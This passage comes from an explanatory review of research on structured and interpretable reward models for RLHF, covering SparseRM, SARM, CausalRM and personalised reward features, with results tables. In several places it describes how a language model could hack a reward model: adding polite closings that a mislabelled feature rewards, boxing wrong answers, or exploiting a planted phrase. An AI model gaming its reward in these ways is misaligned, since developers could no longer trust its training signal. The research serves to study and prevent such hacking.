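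Trained on about 1,000 pairs per task with a 9-billion-parameter language model, SparseRM was 94.4% accurate on a safety dataset, 90.2% on red-teaming prompts (which try to provoke harmful answers) and 93.6% on questions about truthfulness. It beat most of the fine-tuned baselines. Using random directions instead of sparse features worked nearly as well, with accuracies of 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from what the frozen language model already represents, not from the choice of sparse features.

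SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM, because a state can point partly along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, and the small network can combine the measurements in complicated ways.

Liu and colleagues included a mild test of optimisation. They generated pairs of responses with a language model, discarded the pairs that the reward model ranked the wrong way round, and trained the language model on the rest with DPO for up to five rounds. The figures are the trained language models' accuracy scores, in per cent.

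| Reward model used as a filter | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard scalar model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| GRM | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Same small network reading the full internal state | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

The version that reads the full internal state was as accurate as SparseRM or slightly better on held-out pairs, but produced slightly worse language models. Liu and colleagues conclude that sparse features generalise better to the responses a language model generates during training. But the differences are small. With 1,000 test examples, a safety score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap. Filtering pairs also gives the language model much less opportunity to exploit the reward model than a long reinforcement learning run does.

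### When a feature has the wrong name

A feature's name can be readable but misleading. GPT-4o named SARM's features based on texts that activated them, and the examples printed in the paper do not always fit the names. A feature labelled "Ethical considerations" was active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This feature has a positive weight, and SARM uses feature activations from the end of the response. If the feature responds to polite closings in general, a language model could raise its reward by adding one. Two of the three printed examples for another positively weighted feature, labelled "Calculations and programming", end by announcing a boxed final answer.

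In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal states for these responses, then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups.

The selected features separated high-reward from low-reward responses cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. But the features may mostly have recorded whether a response was complete, rather than whether its reasoning was good. Among the high-reward responses, 99% contained a boxed answer and all had finished their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward responses.

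To check this, the researchers tried to tell the groups apart without the autoencoder. They measured success as the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier based on words and phrases scored 0.84. Another scored 0.70 using only the response's length and whether it had a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer, although this score varied widely between test splits.

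They also applied an autoencoder trained on ordinary text to the same responses, and it did not separate the groups at all. They conclude that the clean separation came from fitting and selecting features on the same curated data, and that the features mostly captured completeness.

Complete answers often are better, so a reward model has some reason to value them. But a developer might trust a feature called "mathematical reasoning" while the language model learns to put wrong answers in boxes. Nagilla and colleagues did not observe this kind of hacking, because they studied an autoencoder and not a reward model. Their simple classifiers would be an easy way to check any reward model whose features are named after training.

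### Structure that nobody can read

CausalRM provides a test of whether structure needs readable names to be useful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, in which the network splits its internal state into two parts, neither of which has named components. The "causal" part determines the reward, and the "non-causal" part should hold irrelevant properties such as length.

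Training splits the state into a causal and a non-causal part using four objectives. The causal part has to predict people's choices, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. The two parts together have to reconstruct the original state. An adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the network is trained to make those predictions fail.

Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on mathematics and used PPO to optimise a language model against each. Their gold reward was whether the final answer was correct, which is a better standard than another model's score. Two of the baselines also have unnamed structure. InfoRM limits the information that reaches the reward head, and GoalRM trains the internal state to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The table shows average percentages on problems from the same sources as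 the training data and on problems from other sources.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, same sources | Pairs ranked correctly, other sources | Answers correct after PPO, same sources | Answers correct after PPO, other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

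Before reinforcement learning, the language model got 66.9% and 80.0% of answers right. With CausalRM, the proxy reward and the share of correct answers rose together throughout training. With the baselines, the share of correct answers fell at some stage, and with InfoRM it collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Unnamed structure can therefore improve robustness or make it much worse. Accuracy on pairs did little to predict the collapse, since InfoRM was within two points of the standard model.

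CausalRM was also less affected than two other reward models by a misleading cue in the training data. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, InfoRM's was 4.0 points lower and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

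The limit on information is a more likely explanation for this result than the separation of causal from non-causal features, since InfoRM has a similar limit and also lost much less accuracy than the standard model. Preference data alone cannot show whether people chose a response for its phrase or its content. The adversary even works against the separation, because it strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts choices, and the planted phrase predicts them well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports better resistance to overoptimisation from another kind of internal structure, based on sparse, non-negative factors.

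### Learned features for individual users

Compositional preference models needed only about 500 comparisons to become stable, and readable features might seem to be the reason. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, achieved similar efficiency with features that have no names. Their reward for a user h is

r = φ(prompt, response) · w_h

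where φ is a list of features that the network learns and w_h holds that user's weights. Training uses comparisons from many people, labelled by person, and fits the features and everyone's weights together. For a new user, the features stay fixed and logistic regression fits only the new weights, as in a compositional preference model.

The features are hard to interpret because the preference data cannot determine which set of features to name. A developer could replace the features with different mixtures of the originals and adjust the weights to compensate, and every reward would stay the same.

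Barreto and colleagues tested the method with simulated users whose preferences depended on four known properties. In one experiment, the training users came in groups with opposite tastes. An ordinary reward model predicted a new user's choices no better than chance, because the conflicting labels cancelled out. The feature model still learned useful features. With 10 comparisons from each new user, it predicted choices better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did for two of three users, and about as well for the third. The two language models had the same 10 comparisons in their prompts.

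The researchers also used the personalised rewards for best-of-n selection. In this test the four properties were simple ones, such as length and the number of adjectives, so a program could calculate each user's true reward exactly. After 30 comparisons from one user, the feature model chose a better response for that user than the ordinary reward model did 66% of the time, excluding ties, when selecting from 40 responses. Its advantage grew as n increased.

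This suggests that little data is needed because only a few weights are fitted to good features, whether or not anyone can interpret them. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because choosing from 40 responses applies only about 2.7 nats of optimisation pressure and the ordinary model was at a disadvantage, as it had no information about the individual user.
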